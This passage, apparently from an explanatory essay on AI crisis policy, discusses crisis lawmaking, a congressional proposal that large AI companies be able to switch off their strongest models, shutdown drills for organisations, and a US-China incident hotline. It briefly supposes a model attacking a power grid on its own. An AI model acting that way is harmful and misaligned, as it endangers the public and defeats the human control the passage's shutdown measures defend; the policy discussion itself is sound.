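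The paper concedes that crises have not reliably produced good rules. It predicts that a crisis will speed up decisions and weaken vetoes, but the same pressures helped produce the PATRIOT Act. A law drafted in advance is safer only if its opponents have already had a real chance to attack it. In 2001, Congress already had a model for delayed-notice searches because it had dropped a similar rule from another bill the year before.

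Practical preparation is less controversial. Kornbluh describes a proposal by two members of Congress, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, that would require the biggest AI companies to be able to switch off their strongest models. Bureau of AI advises organizations to write down who can disable each important system, how long it takes and what else stops working, and then hold a drill. A hospital or bank that relies on a model needs to know this before a governor orders the model off. Amodei welcomes White House steps toward a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

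Britain's planners rehearsed for influenza and then faced a coronavirus, so it makes sense to begin with measures that would help in several kinds of crisis. An off switch would help whether a model is attacking a power grid by itself or helping a criminal do it, but not if someone has already stolen the weights.
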